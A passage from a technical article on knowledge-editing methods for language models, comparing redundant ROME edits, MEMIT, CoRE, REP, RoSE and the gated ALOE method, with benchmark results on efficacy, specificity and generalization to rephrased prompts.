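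The copies do seem to help with rephrased questions about the edited fact itself, where using six layers raised accuracy from 92.5% to 97.5% for first facts and from 79.7% to 91.6% for second facts. He and colleagues suggest that more copies give the model more chances to retrieve the fact. But copies can interfere with each other. With layers 5 and 15, accuracy on second facts was 59.6%, well below the result for layer 5 alone.

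The procedure itself creates key drift. ROME computes each stored key in the unedited model, but once the matrices are combined, the edit at layer 5 changes the residual stream that reaches layer 8 and above. The subject's keys there no longer match the stored ones, even on the original editing prompt. Each edit is also strong enough to change the answer on its own, so several together can overshoot. MEMIT's layer-by-layer procedure avoids both problems.

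### A trained trigger in place of similarity

ALOE, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, gives every edit a trained address and a separate write direction. Let $h$ be the input to the down-projection at any token, and $\bar{h}$ the same vector scaled to length 1. With $a_i$ for the address of edit $i$ and $u_i$ for its write direction, the edited layer computes

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i u_i\,\phi\big(s_i(a_i^T\bar{h} - \tau_i)\big)$$

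Each edit $i$ has its own threshold $\tau_i$ and steepness $s_i$. The function $\phi$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with its lowest values set to exactly zero. Unlike a ROME edit, an ALOE edit adds nothing at a token whose state doesn't match the edit's address.

Li and colleagues build the addresses in several steps:

1. They train a similarity measure on paraphrases of each request, on unrelated prompts, and on prompts about the same subject with a different relation. The request should score high with its paraphrases and low with the others.
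2. They turn this measure into one address per edit and refine the addresses on states that the model passes through while generating text.
3. They set each threshold and steepness so that the lowest-scoring state that should trigger the edit gets a gate value of 0.9, while the highest-scoring state that should not gets zero.
4. They fit all the write directions together, with the gates fixed, so that edits with overlapping addresses don't disturb one another.

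ALOE's address covers the relation as well as the subject, so ALOE can avoid an error that *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports for MEMIT. When asked about a different relation of the edited subject, models ranked the edit's new object above the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases. For the same relation of another subject, the figure was 18% to 21%. Matching subject keys more closely would not fix this error and could make it more frequent.

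Li and colleagues tested ALOE with 839 to 1,301 edits in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Across three benchmarks, efficacy was between 95.5% and 99.9% and specificity between 98.1% and 100%, but only 21.7% to 47.2% of rephrased prompts produced the new answer. Such low scores aren't inevitable after this many edits, since AlphaEdit reached 89.1% on rephrasings with 100% specificity on zsRE in Llama-2-7B, where ALOE reached 46.4% on rephrasings. On CounterFact in Llama-3.1, though, AlphaEdit's specificity was only 32.5%.

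The gates explain much of this weakness. In Llama-3.1 with 839 CounterFact edits, the average gate value was 0.860 on the original requests and 0.057 on rephrasings. ALOE avoids unwanted effects on other subjects but is very sensitive to changes in the model's internal state.

The calibration rule makes this sensitivity almost unavoidable. The sigmoid reaches 0.9 at an input of 2.2, and the cut-off to zero is at −6.9. A state whose score is halfway between the two calibration points has an input of about −2.35, so its gate value is about 0.09. If the highest-scoring unwanted state lies further below the cut-off, the halfway value is even lower. An ALOE edit at 9% strength probably can't change the answer, whereas a ROME edit that falls to half strength still can.

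In a separate test on new subjects, the trained similarity measure scored 99.1% of the prompts that should trigger an edit above the threshold, compared with 18.0% when Li and colleagues used the model's raw activations. It also picked a subject's correct relation from 16 candidates 85.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for raw activations. So the model's states contain the information needed to recognize a paraphrase, and ALOE apparently loses much of it when it turns the measure into gates.

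However, efficacy depends heavily on the refinement. Removing the calibration lowered efficacy by 24.8 points and specificity by 96.5 points, although it slightly improved results on rephrasings. The edits take comparatively little storage. Each one adds 18,432 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B for the address and the write direction, so the total grows in proportion to the number of edits.

### What each method needs to know about future prompts

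| Method | What it needs besides the new fact |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Short texts that could precede any subject |
| CoRE | The old object, and sentences that mention it, the subject or the new object |
| REP | Other names for the subject, and examples of the contexts it will appear in |
| RoSE | The forms in which users will ask about the fact, and all the other facts to be changed about the same subject |
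| Redundant editing | No sample prompts, only a choice of layers |
| ALOE | Paraphrases of the request, related and unrelated prompts that should not trigger it, and text generated by the model |

CoRE's requirements are the easiest to meet. An edit request already names the subject and the new object, and prompting the unedited model usually gives the old object. REP and ALOE need someone to collect examples for each fact. Both work much better on the prompts used to prepare the edit than on new wordings.

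*Generalizable Model Editing* gives a general reason for this difficulty. Many different models can answer the editing prompt correctly and still give different answers to every other prompt, so the edit request alone doesn't determine what the edited model should do on those prompts. Adding examples determines the model's behavior only on those examples. Its behavior on all other prompts depends on assumptions built into the editing method, such as ROME's assumption that similar keys should get similar shares of the edit.

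The same work reports that some of the difficulty disappears when people use recent models as chatbots. After edits with older methods, the models often answered complex questions correctly, apparently because they could combine the new fact with other knowledge in a written answer. He and colleagues had designed their two-hop test to get direct answers without written reasoning. A model that first writes the name of the tallest building can then retrieve its location from that name, so the edit no longer has to be copied into later layers. This approach requires less knowledge of future prompts, but the edit still has to work when the model writes the subject's name in its own reply.

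The operator of a chat service knows in advance what template and system text future prompts will contain, and could compute the stored key from prompts that include them. CoRE's prefixes and REP's training texts don't contain a chat template, so the effect of this change on key match is still unmeasured.
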